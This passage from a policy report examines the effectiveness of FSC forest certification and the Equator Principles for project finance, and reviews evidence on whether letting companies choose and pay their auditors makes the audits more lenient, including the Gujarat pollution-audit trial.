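| Sweden | Breaches of rules on valuable habitats | No reduction |
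| Northern Honduras | Logging practices and regrowth | Better practices, but fewer young trees |
| Brazilian Amazon | Several environmental outcomes | Minor effects |
| Gabon and Republic of Congo | Mammals on camera | More large mammals |

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. A logging company can stay within every limit on felling while hunters use its roads to empty the forest of animals. Satellite images would look the same if the company kept hunters out. In Mexico, certification sometimes covered only part of a forest, while the satellite figures covered all of it, so those figures could include clearing on land the auditors never examined.

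The comparison group matters too. Blackman and colleagues examined whether forests in Mexico changed after certification, while Zwerts and colleagues examined whether certified concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo were better than their neighbours. A label could reliably identify good companies without having improved them. It would still be useful to people buying wood products, but it would do little for forests whose managers never wanted to be certified.

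### Expelling companies and losing members

A certifier can withdraw a single forest's certificate, and FSC can cut ties with an entire corporate group, which it calls disassociation. FSC's Policy for Association forbids practices such as illegal logging, permanent deforestation and violations of workers' rights, even in uncertified forests. If the policy covered only certified forests, a company could earn the FSC label with one well-run forest while destroying others.

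When FSC receives a credible allegation against a company, it can appoint independent investigators. A panel uses their report to decide whether FSC should disassociate from the company, and FSC's board reviews any decision to do so. A disassociated company loses its certificates and can return only after making amends and changing how it works. FSC has ended its disassociation from HS Timber Group, for example.

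The 33 NGOs wrote in 2021 that FSC usually disassociated from a company only after campaigners or journalists had exposed it. They also thought conglomerates could escape the policy, because it applied only where the parent company owned at least 51% of the offending business. FSC says it wants to do more to find violations itself.

Greenpeace International, a founding member, let its membership lapse in 2018. In a report carried by Fox News, it said FSC had become a "tool for forestry and timber extraction". FSC's *Statement about Greenpeace International* (2018) said instead that Greenpeace was decentralising and would let its national offices decide for themselves, and that Greenpeace USA remained strongly supportive. Decentralisation may explain the timing but not the criticism, and Greenpeace's offices in Indonesia and Russia later signed the NGOs' letter.

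If FSC became much stricter, companies could move to an easier label. ICIJ found that environmental groups and forestry experts often consider FSC's standards more rigorous than PEFC's, though PEFC denies that it favours industry. VicForests had been certified since 2007 under an Australian scheme endorsed by PEFC. While it held that certificate, it met only 15 of 23 key indicators in one FSC audit, according to Timberbiz, a trade news site. VicForests still kept applying to FSC, which suggests that a strict label can keep its appeal if customers value it.

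FSC has also defended its record by pointing to weaker rivals. It argued that leaving Ukraine would solve nothing, since only weaker schemes would remain. The NGOs agreed that PEFC, a rival scheme, had similar or worse problems, but replied that "FSC's aim is not to be the least bad wood label".

### The new auditing rules

FSC published new rules for certifiers in April 2025. They took effect that October, and the transition period for the forest auditing standard ends in March 2027. FSC's *Newly revised standards for certification bodies published* (2025) lists the main changes. Forest managers must resolve nonconformities before they can obtain or keep a certificate. Certifiers have clearer duties to monitor their auditors' performance and can suspend auditors who perform poorly. They also face extra requirements where the risk of fraud or other abuse is high. None of the listed changes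 affects who pays the certifier.

Participation in the consultation on the draft was much less balanced than FSC's voting. FSC's *Public consultation on the general requirements for certification bodies and related procedures* (2025) counted 98 participants, including 27 from certifiers. Of the 46 who were FSC members, 31 belonged to the economic chamber, ten to the environmental and five to the social. Some participants wanted certifiers to have 24 months to adapt to the new procedure for nonconformities. FSC refused, but it amended the procedure to keep the change as small as the international standard allowed. Environmental and social groups could take part, but few did, perhaps because commenting on technical rules for auditors is a poor use of a small NGO's time.

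The main reason for the revision was European law, which requires certifiers in the European Union to be accredited by national accreditation bodies, one per country. Five years earlier, FSC had praised its reliance on ASI alone as a way to keep standards consistent worldwide. Under the new system, a certifier needs accreditation from a national body or from ASI's North American arm, as well as separate checks by ASI. European reviews of the certification schemes have been slow, so the North American arm is accrediting European certifiers in the meantime. ASI assures certifiers that the same assessment teams will do the work, so this part of the change is mostly administrative for now.

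A review of FSC by the German accreditation body, DAkkS, has already led to a proposed minimum length for forest audits, on which FSC (2026) consulted from May to July. Certifiers have so far set their own minimum audit times under general FSC guidance. A certifier that competes on price has a reason to keep audits short, and an auditor with less time can visit fewer sites and speak to fewer workers.

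## What do the Equator Principles achieve without a central assessor?

The Forest Stewardship Council has a body that checks its certifiers, but nobody does the same for banks that sign the Equator Principles. Outside consultants examine the riskier dams, mines and pipelines that the banks finance, but each bank decides how closely to look at a project, whether it is good enough, and who reviews the bank's own record. The Principles have given lenders a common procedure and contractual rights over borrowers, but there is much less evidence that they have prevented harm.

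### From loan application to annual report

Suppose a company wants to borrow $600 million to build a dam in a lower-income country, and the reservoir will flood several villages. Under the fourth version of the Equator Principles, the bank first sorts the project by risk. The dam belongs in Category A, which is for projects that could cause serious harm that is diverse, irreversible or unprecedented. Category B covers limited and mostly reversible harm, and Category C covers little or no harm.

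The company must then assess the dam's likely effects, including on human rights and the climate, and write a plan for managing them. In a lower-income country it must also meet the standards of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies. For the dam, this would mean consulting the villagers, resettling and compensating them, and giving them a way to complain. If the plans fall short, the bank and the company agree on an action plan to close the gaps. The bank may also accept what the Principles call a "justified deviation" from the standards.

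An independent consultant reviews the company's documents for the lenders and later monitors the dam. In the loan contract, the company makes binding promises, called covenants, to follow its plans and report on its progress. The bank also publishes an annual count of the projects it has financed under the Principles, and names them if the clients consent.

The Equator Principles cover loans for projects that cost at least $10 million. They also cover some larger corporate loans, but only if most of the money is for one project that the borrower controls. If a company paid for a dam out of a general loan for its whole business, the bank would not have to apply the Principles.

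### Who checks the bank

The consultant examines the dam but has no mandate to judge the bank. The bank might have required a much lighter assessment if it had put the dam in Category B. If it accepted a poor resettlement plan as a justified deviation, people not involved in the loan might never find out.

The central office could not do much about this. It has a chief executive, a technical adviser and a secretariat equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, according to the Equator Principles. It does not verify how banks apply the rules.

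According to the Equator Principles' *Becoming a Signatory*, new signatories spend about 18 months on probation. During that time, they discuss their progress with the office, submit a full report and undergo their first Independent Review. A bank can use its own staff for this review, despite its name.

BNP Paribas, a French bank that has helped write the Principles, carried out its first such review in 2026. According to its *Reporting on Equator Principles Implementation 2025* (2026), an internal consulting team with no role in applying the Principles examined the bank's procedures and a sample of eight transactions. The team concluded that the bank was generally well equipped but recommended better screening of corporate loans to identify those that fall under the Principles. This finding is useful because a loan the bank fails to identify would also be missing from its annual count.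 But readers don't learn which eight transactions the team examined or whether it found any mistakes in them.

The *Equator Principles Report 2025* from EIFO, Denmark's export credit agency, describes a similar exercise. EIFO's compliance department reviewed the work of its sustainability department, partly to prepare for future independent reviews. Internal reviewers can see confidential files that an outsider might not get. Separating them from the lending team gives them some independence, although they still work for the institution they are judging.

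The annual reports also show how much depends on the banks' own risk ratings. BNP Paribas put one of its 69 transactions for 2025 in Category A, while EIFO put three of the five it tabulated in that category. The two lenders finance different projects, so the difference does not show that either made a mistake. BNP Paribas also has a B+ category for riskier B projects, which it tries to hold to the same standard as Category A. An outsider could not tell from these totals whether two banks would give the same dam the same rating.

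Banks can be removed from the Equator Principles list for failing to report. 3BL Media reported that, under rules introduced in 2010, a bank that missed its annual report received a reminder. After three months it was publicly named and given a final warning, and after three more it was removed from the list. These rules penalized missing reports, so they did little to deter a bank that reported on time from rating its projects too generously.

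### Four versions, and a review without a date

The signatories vote on each revision. The Equator Principles have grown considerably since the original text.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| First (2003) | Covered projects costing at least $50 million |
| Second (2006) | Lowered the threshold to $10 million, adopted the IFC's current set of standards and required complaints procedures at projects |
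| Third (2013) | Added some corporate loans and bridge loans, greenhouse gas estimates and stronger rules on consultation |
| Fourth (2020) | Added some refinancing, and assessments of climate risk and human rights |

The fourth version took effect on 1 October 2020 and is still current. In November 2022 the Equator Principles Association, which then represented the signatories, told campaigners that it was not planning an update. A year later it announced a review that would begin in 2024 and take several years. As of July 2026, BankTrack could find no published timetable.

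A working group led by four institutions, including BNP Paribas and Standard Chartered, is choosing topics for a possible update to the Principles. The Equator Principles (2025) reported after that year's annual meeting that the IFC is also revising its standards, on which the Principles are based. It would make sense for the banks to wait for the IFC, though they have not given this as the reason for the delay.

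In the meantime, the central office has issued guidance on particular subjects, most recently data centres in June 2026. The guidance creates no obligations for banks beyond those in the Principles.

### What changed at the banks and at the projects

The Principles have succeeded in attracting banks. *Self-Regulation in Collaborative Environments* (Bos, Contreras and Kleimeier, 2016) found that a bank was more likely to sign if it had already shared large loans with signatories. This makes commercial sense, since a bank that knows the procedure is an easier partner. It also means that a long list of signatories is weak evidence of how much each bank cares about the people affected by the projects it finances.

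The effect on the banks' own conduct is less clear. The 2016 paper on the Equator Principles for a United Nations inquiry, which drew on interviews and signatories' reports, concluded that the Principles did not significantly change the institutions that adopted them. It recommended minimum sustainability thresholds for projects and a way to enforce compliance.

BNP Paribas and EIFO both describe procedures that look substantial on paper. At BNP Paribas, specialists challenge the lending team's risk rating, and the credit committee discusses every Category A project. At EIFO, the sustainability staff send their recommendation directly to the committee that decides on the loan. These descriptions don't contradict the United Nations paper, because a bank may have had similar procedures before it signed, or may have added a step that rarely changes a decision. To judge the Principles' effect,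 researchers would need to know which loans the banks refused or altered because of them, and neither report lists any.

The most specific evidence about the projects themselves comes from BankTrack, which campaigns for stricter rules. In 2020 it examined 37 projects in high-risk sectors such as oil, mining and hydropower. For each, it looked for evidence of a process for consulting local people and a procedure for handling their complaints. Evidence of one or both was missing in 24 projects (65%), including 16 (43%) where BankTrack found neither.

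A company might run a complaints procedure without advertising it, so the missing evidence does not prove that none existed. But if a professional campaign group cannot find a procedure, it is unlikely to be much use to a farmer. BankTrack then studied nine projects more closely, and affected communities reported poor consultation and no effective way to get redress. BankTrack chose projects where trouble was likely, so its percentages do not apply to everything that signatories finance. It also did not compare them with similar projects financed outside the Principles, as Blackman and colleagues did with forests in Mexico, so the Principles could have improved some of these projects and still left them in a bad state.

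BankTrack built a searchable database of project names because the official website was hard to search and had lost older entries. The one visible effect of BankTrack's work came in 2021, when the Equator Principles Association published its own database. Many names are still missing because a bank may withhold a project's name if the owner does not consent.

### The Dakota Access Pipeline

The best-known test of the Principles was the Dakota Access Pipeline, which was to carry oil about 1,900 kilometres from North Dakota to Illinois. Its route crossed under Lake Oahe, a reservoir on the Missouri River, just upstream of the Standing Rock Sioux reservation. The tribe drew its drinking water from the river. It sued in July 2016, saying that the government had not properly consulted it. Thousands of people joined protest camps near the crossing.

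In August 2016, 17 banks, most of them signatories to the Equator Principles, agreed to lend $2.5 billion for the project. The Principles allowed this because of how they treated "designated" countries, which are OECD members that the World Bank classes as high-income. Signatories assume that these countries have strong laws and institutions, and do not check this themselves. Under the third version of the Principles, a project in a designated country mainly had to comply with national law. The IFC's standards, which can require the consent of Indigenous peoples for projects on their traditional land, did not apply directly.

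In November 2016 campaigners asked the signatories' association to halt funding for the pipeline. The lenders hired the law firm Foley Hoag, which also assesses companies for the Global Network Initiative, to review how the developer had dealt with the tribes. This review came after the banks had agreed to lend and most of the pipeline had been laid. In spring 2017 ING, DNB and BNP Paribas sold their shares of the loan. The sales ended those banks' involvement but did not stop the pipeline, which began carrying oil that June.

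In 2020 a federal judge ruled that the Army Corps of Engineers should have prepared a full environmental impact statement before it allowed the crossing. An appeals court agreed in 2021, though the oil kept flowing. The banks had relied on American law to protect the people along the route, but American officials had not fully complied with it.

The case did lead to new rules. Ten banks wrote to the association in 2017 about its treatment of designated countries, and BNP Paribas was among the signatories that asked for a review. BankTrack and Indigenous organisations ran the "Equator Banks, Act!" campaign. In October 2017 the association committed to revising the Principles, and it adopted the fourth version in November 2019, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Updated version of Equator Principles released* (2019).

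The law firm Milbank explains in *The New Equator Principles* (2020) that projects in rich countries can now face requirements beyond national law. Banks must consider whether any of the IFC's standards would help with a project's particular risks, though they may use the standards only as guidance. Barrett, Davies and Green point out in *Equator Principles Association Adopts Equator Principles 4* (2019) that the section on Indigenous peoples requires the company to consult them. But a bank can still lend without clear consent if it judges that departing from the IFC's standard is justified.

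If the fourth version had been in force in 2016, the banks would probably have had to look at the tribe's objections before they lent, but the tribe would not have had a veto. The campaign had also demanded an end to finance for new fossil fuel projects, which the signatories did not accept. BankTrack thinks the revision failed to achieve the campaign's aims.

### Complaints about a bank

Villagers displaced by the hypothetical dam can use the project's complaints procedure if they think the company has broken its promises, but the Principles provide no central body to complain to if they think the bank should never have approved the loan.

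The signatories have discussed this gap for years. At their 2018 annual meeting, participants recognised a need to improve accountability and the handling of complaints, according to Accountability Counsel's *Equator Principles (EPs)*. In 2019 the association promised to consider a central procedure, but its chair later said there would not be one. In June 2024 United Nations human rights experts wrote to express concern about the refusal, and the chief executive replied by pointing to the procedures at individual projects. BankTrack's *UN experts warn banking sector’s Equator Principles on lack of accountability* (2024) reports that the steering committee later said it considered its obligations met.

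By then BankTrack had set up its own channel, which forwards complaints to the central office and the banks. In the first complaint, made in December 2025, six groups argued that Papua LNG, a planned gas project in Papua New Guinea, threatened local people's rights, wildlife and the climate. The office replied that it could not handle complaints about financial services and forwarded the complaint to the bank concerned. The complainants took this to be MUFG, the Japanese bank arranging the project's finance. MUFG also leads the signatories' training group.

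By June 2026, 27 signatories had ruled out direct finance for Papua LNG, 14 of them after the complaint, according to BankTrack's *Equator Principles' failure to consider Papua LNG complaint reinforces need for accountability* (2026). The complainants credit the complaint with spurring banks to act. It may have helped, but campaigners were also lobbying the banks at the time, and some banks may have had no interest in the project anyway. The episode suggests that signatories respond to detailed allegations even when the central office will not investigate them. It also shows that signatories can judge the same project very differently.

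### Contracts and common rules

The strongest argument for the Principles is that they turn a voluntary promise into a contract, so the borrower remains bound by the loan agreement even if the bank leaves the Principles. BNP Paribas calls this one of the scheme's major strengths. EIFO reports that it wrote compliance into every transaction under the Principles and monitors each project at least once a year during construction and operation. If the dam company stopped paying compensation to the villagers, the lenders could demand that it resume, and could eventually treat the failure as a default. An assessor for the Global Network Initiative has no comparable power over a technology company.

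However, only the lenders can use this power. The villagers are not parties to the contract and may never see it. A bank that declares a default may also risk its own money, because a half-built dam earns nothing to repay the loan. Lenders therefore have good reason to negotiate at length, which may suit the villagers if the borrower improves, but not if it is stalling.

Common rules also make it harder for banks to undercut one another. Without them, a bank that insisted on a proper resettlement plan could lose the loan to a rival that did not. Large projects usually need several lenders, so one strict signatory can raise the standard for all of them. The fourth version of the Principles encourages this by letting banks in the same deal share information about environmental and social risks.

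Competition law restricts agreements between rival banks, and the Equator Principles direct signatories to decide independently and not to propose a collective boycott of any client, sector or project. Signatories should also assume that any client can comply, given enough willingness and time. The common rules can therefore require every signatory to ask a dam company for a resettlement plan, but they cannot commit signatories to refusing to finance the dam.

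### The American banks leave

In March 2024, JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo disappeared from the list of Equator Principles signatories. Citi had boasted of being a founding signatory, according to the Sierra Club's *Big 4 US Banks Abandon Standards to Protect Environment and Communities* (2024).

*JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BoA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles* (Jessop, Binnie and Kerber, Reuters, 2024) reports the banks' explanations. Citi and Wells Fargo cited a restructuring of the organisation. JPMorgan said it had enough in-house expertise not to need membership and was "never bound by third-party dictates or approvals". Bank of America said the Principles' objectives would remain in its risk policy, which refers to its ability to make independent decisions. All four said the Principles would continue to inform their work.

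The restructuring took effect on 1 January 2024, when a company, Equator Principles Limited, replaced the old association. Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group* links the exits to changes in governance and in the rules for signatories, but neither Citi nor Wells Fargo told Reuters which change was the problem. Republican politicians had also been suggesting that membership of such groups could breach competition law, and other financial companies had already left similar initiatives. None of the four banks gave this as its reason, though it may well explain why they left at about the same time.

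The annual fee is unlikely to explain Wells Fargo's departure, since £7,500 (the 2026 rate) is trivial for a bank of that size. The staff time, annual reports, reviews and commitment not to finance projects that failed the Principles were larger burdens. Wells Fargo said it would now take the Principles into account "where we deem appropriate". As a signatory, it had to apply them to every project within their scope, though it had a good deal of discretion over how.

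The scheme has survived the departures. According to the Equator Principles, the number of transactions under the scheme rose by 25% in 2024. Commerzbank joined in 2025 and Sweden's export credit agency EKN in September 2026, although the Nordic bank Nordea left in April 2026. Net Zero Investor's *Nordea exits environmental project finance network* reports that Nordea, like the American banks, says it still considers environmental and social risks when it finances projects. But banks that have left no longer have to publish an annual count of those projects.

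## Does it matter who chooses and pays the assessor?

Technology companies and forest managers choose who assesses them, as do banks that follow the Equator Principles. Research on other kinds of audit suggests that such arrangements make assessors more lenient. In a randomised trial in India, auditors reported much more truthfully when the factories they examined no longer chose or paid them, although the trial also changed other things. Later work suggests that letting companies choose their auditors does more damage than letting companies pay them.

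### Why a dependent assessor is lenient

Suppose a consultancy earns a large part of its income from assessing one company, and it finds a problem that it could describe as either a serious failure or an area for improvement. Even without any threat or bargain, the consultancy knows that the company may hire someone else next time if it chooses the harsher wording.

Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and law professor Cary Coglianese describe this pressure in a Kleinman Center for Energy Policy podcast, *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*. In the voluntary carbon market, developers of projects such as forest protection sell credits for the emissions they say they have prevented, and each hires and pays an auditor to check its claim. Giles says the auditors know that developers are unlikely to rehire them if they reject many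 credits, and that "no one has to say any of this explicitly".

Giles and Coglianese add a second mechanism, unconscious bias. In experiments, people told to imagine that they work for one side of a deal tend to see the facts that side's way, even with nothing at stake. In another experiment, financial auditors had to explain their reasoning to a panel, which was meant to make them more careful but made the bias worse. This is a reason to doubt that questioning assessors afterwards, as reviewers at the Global Network Initiative (GNI) do, will remove bias that was present during the assessment.

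The two researchers also looked at 95 carbon projects already known for serious overclaiming, all registered with Verra, the largest voluntary carbon registry. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025), 64% of the Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024 had validated at least one of these projects. Verra replied in *Beyond the Headlines* that only four auditors were responsible for most of the validations with identified problems. Both statements can be true, but neither shows that the payment arrangement caused the errors, because developers choose and pay the auditors at all the major registries, which leaves no other group for comparison.

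### Four separate choices

The common phrase "companies hire their own auditors" covers four different powers. A company that selects its assessor can look for a lenient one. If it also pays the assessor, it can reward leniency or offer too little money for careful work. If it sets the scope, it can keep even a strict assessor away from the worst problems. And if it can dismiss the assessor or choose a different one next time, it can punish a bad report.

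| Regime | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Network Initiative | The company, from a pool that GNI approves | The company | GNI sets the questions; the company and assessor agree on the cases and countries | The company can pick another assessor next time; GNI controls the pool |
| Fair Labor Association | Its staff (until the early 2000s, the brand) | Brands, through the association's fund | The association sets the code and its staff choose the factories | The association, which signs the contracts and approves the monitors |
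| Forest Stewardship Council | The forest manager, from accredited certifiers | The forest manager | The council sets the standard and minimum sample; the certifier picks the sites | The manager can hire another certifier; Assurance Services International can suspend or drop one |
| Equator Principles (review of the bank) | The bank, which may pick its own staff | The bank | The Principles require a sample of transactions; the bank arranges the rest | The bank |

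The Fair Labor Association (FLA) has gone furthest in taking the power to choose and pay assessors away from companies. But company dues fund much of the FLA, so its monitors still depend indirectly on company money. And the interviews at Russell Athletic's factory in Honduras were weak even though the FLA chose the monitor.

Leniency does the most direct damage in forest certification, where the assessor also makes the final decision.

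### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test, run with the state's pollution regulator, of a different way of organising audits.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times, measure the pollution in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and report to the regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a certificate, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for false reporting. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

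Regulators, auditors and people at the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking the measurements they reported.

The trial ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. The researchers left about half of them, chosen at random, under the old rules. For the other half they made four changes:

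1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

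Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants still audited under the old rules, which let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors were clearly making up readings. For particles in smoke, they reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges' repeat measurements showed 59% above it. The auditors also reported 73% of plants as just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with only 19% in the repeat measurements. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one that passes but isn't suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits.

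The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

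About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than plants under the old rules. The average difference was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

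Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits was 57% under the old rules and only about three percentage points higher under the new ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

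### Which change made the difference?

The trial can't show this, because the researchers introduced the changes together. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected some of the changes to fail alone. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have been valuable, even with some repeat measurements. If nobody had repeated the measurements, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and done no more work, or taken a bribe from the plant.

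Auditors under the new rules reported more pollution from the start, before the bonuses began, so the bonuses cannot explain the whole effect. When the bonuses began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have caused the rise. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat measurements themselves improved accuracy, because audit firms reported more accurately at plants under the old rules after the colleges had checked one of their readings there.

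The trial is more informative about the safeguards that were already in place. Auditors had to be certified and rotation was compulsory, yet they still falsified more than a quarter of their readings. This is a reason to doubt that GNI's similar rules are enough while companies choose their own assessors.

The trial's results are harder to apply to voluntary schemes for two reasons. First, the researchers raised the money for the central pool, so the trial did not test a fund that the assessed companies pay into, such as the FLA's. Second, someone can check a pollution reading by measuring again a few days later, but deciding whether a company closed a factory to get rid of a union takes judgment. A second assessor could interview the workers again or reopen a sample of files, but two honest assessors might still disagree.

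*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, a study of local government, comes closer to testing selection alone. It examines a reform that replaced municipal auditors chosen by local politicians with auditors assigned at random. The reform reached municipalities at different times, which allows the paper to compare them. Municipalities under the new system ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they increased their capacity to raise taxes. The paper attributes these results partly to changes in who became an auditor and partly to changes in auditors' incentives.

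India has since adopted part of the Gujarat model nationally. In August 2025 its Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued audit rules that require random assignment of auditors. The rules leave fees and the method of payment to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits assigned by the project owner. It is therefore unclear how independent the auditors will be.

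### What 16,795 factory audits show

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied the audits that brands use to check their suppliers' working conditions. They used records from one of the world's largest auditing companies, covering 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. They compared different audits of the same factory, which removes the effect of lasting differences between factories, such as their industry.

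Auditors reported 6.5 violations per audit on average. When the supplier or its agent paid, they reported about 0.6 (8%) fewer than when the brand paid. They also reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. A returning auditor may look for the same problems as last time, or may have become friendly with the managers.

The auditors' characteristics mattered too. A team whose best-trained member had taken seven more of the company's courses reported about one more violation. More experienced teams also reported more, though each extra year added less. A postgraduate degree made no detectable difference. All-female teams reported 6% more violations than all-male ones, and mixed teams 7% more. Auditors told the researchers that many factory workers are women and speak more openly to other women.

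Short and colleagues had no independent measure of factory conditions, so they could not tell directly whether a shorter list of violations meant a lenient auditor or a better factory. Leniency more likely explains the effect of payment, because brands usually decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that they did not base that decision on the factory's record. But the study was not a randomised trial, and payment was not among its main hypotheses.

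It also left out violations of the right to organise, because auditors interpreted these differently from country to country. FLA monitors seem to have missed these violations more often than any other kind.

Payment had a much smaller effect than the whole package did in Gujarat. One possible reason is that the auditing company also wanted to satisfy the brands, which needed to know about problems that could damage their reputations. In Gujarat, the plant was the only customer, and the regulator gave most audit reports little more than a formal review.

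### Choosing without paying, and paying without choosing

Pensamiento and Valdés's *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* describes a laboratory experiment that separated payment from selection. Participants, mostly about 20 years old, played firms and auditors. Each auditor saw imperfect evidence about whether a firm was good or bad, then had to report it as one or the other. The auditor's fee was always the same. In one version the firm neither chose nor paid the auditor, in another it only paid, and in a third it did both.

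| What the firm did | Good reports, first study | Good reports, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Neither chose nor paid | 64% | 62% |
| Paid only | 60% | 64% |
| Chose and paid | 74% | 69% |

Being paid by the firm made no clear difference to how lenient auditors were. They were more lenient when the firm had also chosen them, especially when the evidence suggested that the firm was bad. The overall differences in the second study could be due to chance. But when the evidence in that study made a bad firm more likely than a good one, auditors gave a good report 42% of the time if the firm had chosen them, and about 20% of the time otherwise.

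Firms that could choose their auditors also favored lenient ones. The firm with first pick chose an auditor in 65% of cases when that auditor had given good reports more than 80% of the time, but in only 34% to 42% of cases when the auditor had been stricter.

The auditors apparently knew that a firm was probably bad and reported it as good anyway, to return the favour of being chosen. They did not think better of the firms that chose them, so this differs from the unconscious bias that Giles and Coglianese describe. If returning a favour is the main cause, taking away the company's choice of auditor should help even if the company still pays.

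That would be convenient for voluntary schemes, which have few other sources of money, but the experiment is a weak basis for relying on it. The players met as strangers and changed partners every round, while a real assessor may hope for years of work from the same client. The experiment also had no version in which the firm chose the auditor and somebody else paid. Short and colleagues found that auditors reported less when the supplier paid, which is another reason for caution.

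None of these studies separately tested the effect of the power to set the scope. Pensamiento and Valdés quote experienced auditors who say they have little influence over the method and describe "a kind of push to minimize time". Even an independent auditor will miss things if given too little time.

### The case for letting companies choose

A company may be more open with an assessor it trusts. At a 2002 National Research Council workshop, Dara O'Rourke of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that monitors without close ties to a factory's owners might have trouble getting in. The Worker Rights Consortium had similar trouble at Russell Athletic.

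In Gujarat, however, random assignment did not stop plants from cooperating. The law required audits, and 70% of the plants with assigned auditors submitted one in both years, compared with 74% of the other plants in the first year and 64% in the second. The FLA similarly requires member brands to accept monitors they did not pick. The argument about access is strongest where nothing obliges a company to give assessors access, and much weaker where a scheme can make access a condition of membership.

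The need for expertise is a better argument for letting companies choose and pay their assessors. GNI's pool of assessors is small, and the effect of training in the factory audits suggests that competence matters at least as much as who pays. Verra argues that carbon projects differ too much for a standard fee to work, and that the people closest to each project must negotiate the price. Duflo and colleagues accept that random assignment every year may not suit complex work, where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and suggest longer assignments.

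Even in a small field, a scheme could assign specialists from a short list, keep them in place for several years and negotiate their fees itself. Better terms could also attract more firms. In the Gujarat trial, which paid well above the market price, more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed.

Reputation could also keep auditors honest if customers avoid firms that have approved bad projects, but customers will do that only if they want a strict auditor. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They think reputation may work better where there are only a few large auditors, but note that American experience shows this is not enough without regulation. The carbon market is not encouraging either. Giles says that four auditors approved the Kariba forest project, which received up to 30 times the credits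 it deserved, and that all four were still working as auditors.

Verra's main reply is that oversight matters more than who pays. It says it reviews every audit before issuing credits, has suspended four auditors over their work on 37 rice projects, and began scoring auditors' performance in 2024. The Gujarat trial gives this argument some support, because repeat measurements were part of the package that worked. But the colleges in Gujarat collected new evidence at the plants, which is a stronger check than rereading the auditor's report. Verra also earns money from the credits it approves, as Coglianese points out, so it has its own reason to be lenient.

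## What makes a company act on what an assessment finds?

An honest assessor can report that a factory's fire exits are locked, but the owner still has to unlock them. Owners and brands have most reason to act when someone outside the company can use a finding to damage their sales, access to loans or legal position. Most voluntary schemes rely on publication, complaints and penalties to create that pressure, but many have only weak versions of them.

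The broadest evidence comes from MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), which summarises a decade of research on multi-stakeholder initiatives. It covers 40 international schemes, including the Global Network Initiative (GNI), the Fair Labor Association (FLA) and the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), but not the Equator Principles. The researchers interviewed hundreds of people, including the schemes' staff and the people the schemes are meant to protect. They also observed meetings and analysed more than 1,500 pages of rules.

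### Publication

Suppose a clothing brand's supplier needs to spend $100,000 on fire doors. If the assessor's report is confidential, the brand and the supplier can put off the work with little consequence. If the report is public and names them both, a journalist can ask about the doors, a rival inspector can visit, and a large customer can threaten to buy elsewhere. Publication makes delay riskier for a company if someone with power over it reads the report and cares about the findings.

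Many schemes publish too little for this to happen. Of the schemes MSI Integrity reviewed that monitor their members, only half put the monitoring reports online, and the quality of the reports varied considerably. In their 2017 database of 45 schemes, MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center found that 11 of the 41 that evaluated members did not require a written record of the evaluation. Punishments can also be hard to trace, as only 11 of 18 schemes with the power to discipline members listed those they had suspended or expelled.

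The Fair Wear Foundation, a clothing industry scheme, publishes a report on each member that tracks whether the company is improving or declining on each standard. A buyer can use the report to ask why a particular problem got worse, which a single overall verdict would not allow.

GNI's main argument for secrecy is that disclosure could show governments how companies resist them. That argument does not apply to a locked fire exit, because the people most at risk benefit from knowing about it.

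### Complaints

A complaints procedure lets workers, who see the factory every day, report a problem when it happens. An inspector may come only once in several years, so without complaints a manager could rely on tidying up before the visit. Complaints can also reveal things that inspections miss, as complaints to the FLA about union rights did. If the scheme has enough power over the company, the person who complained may get their job or wages back.

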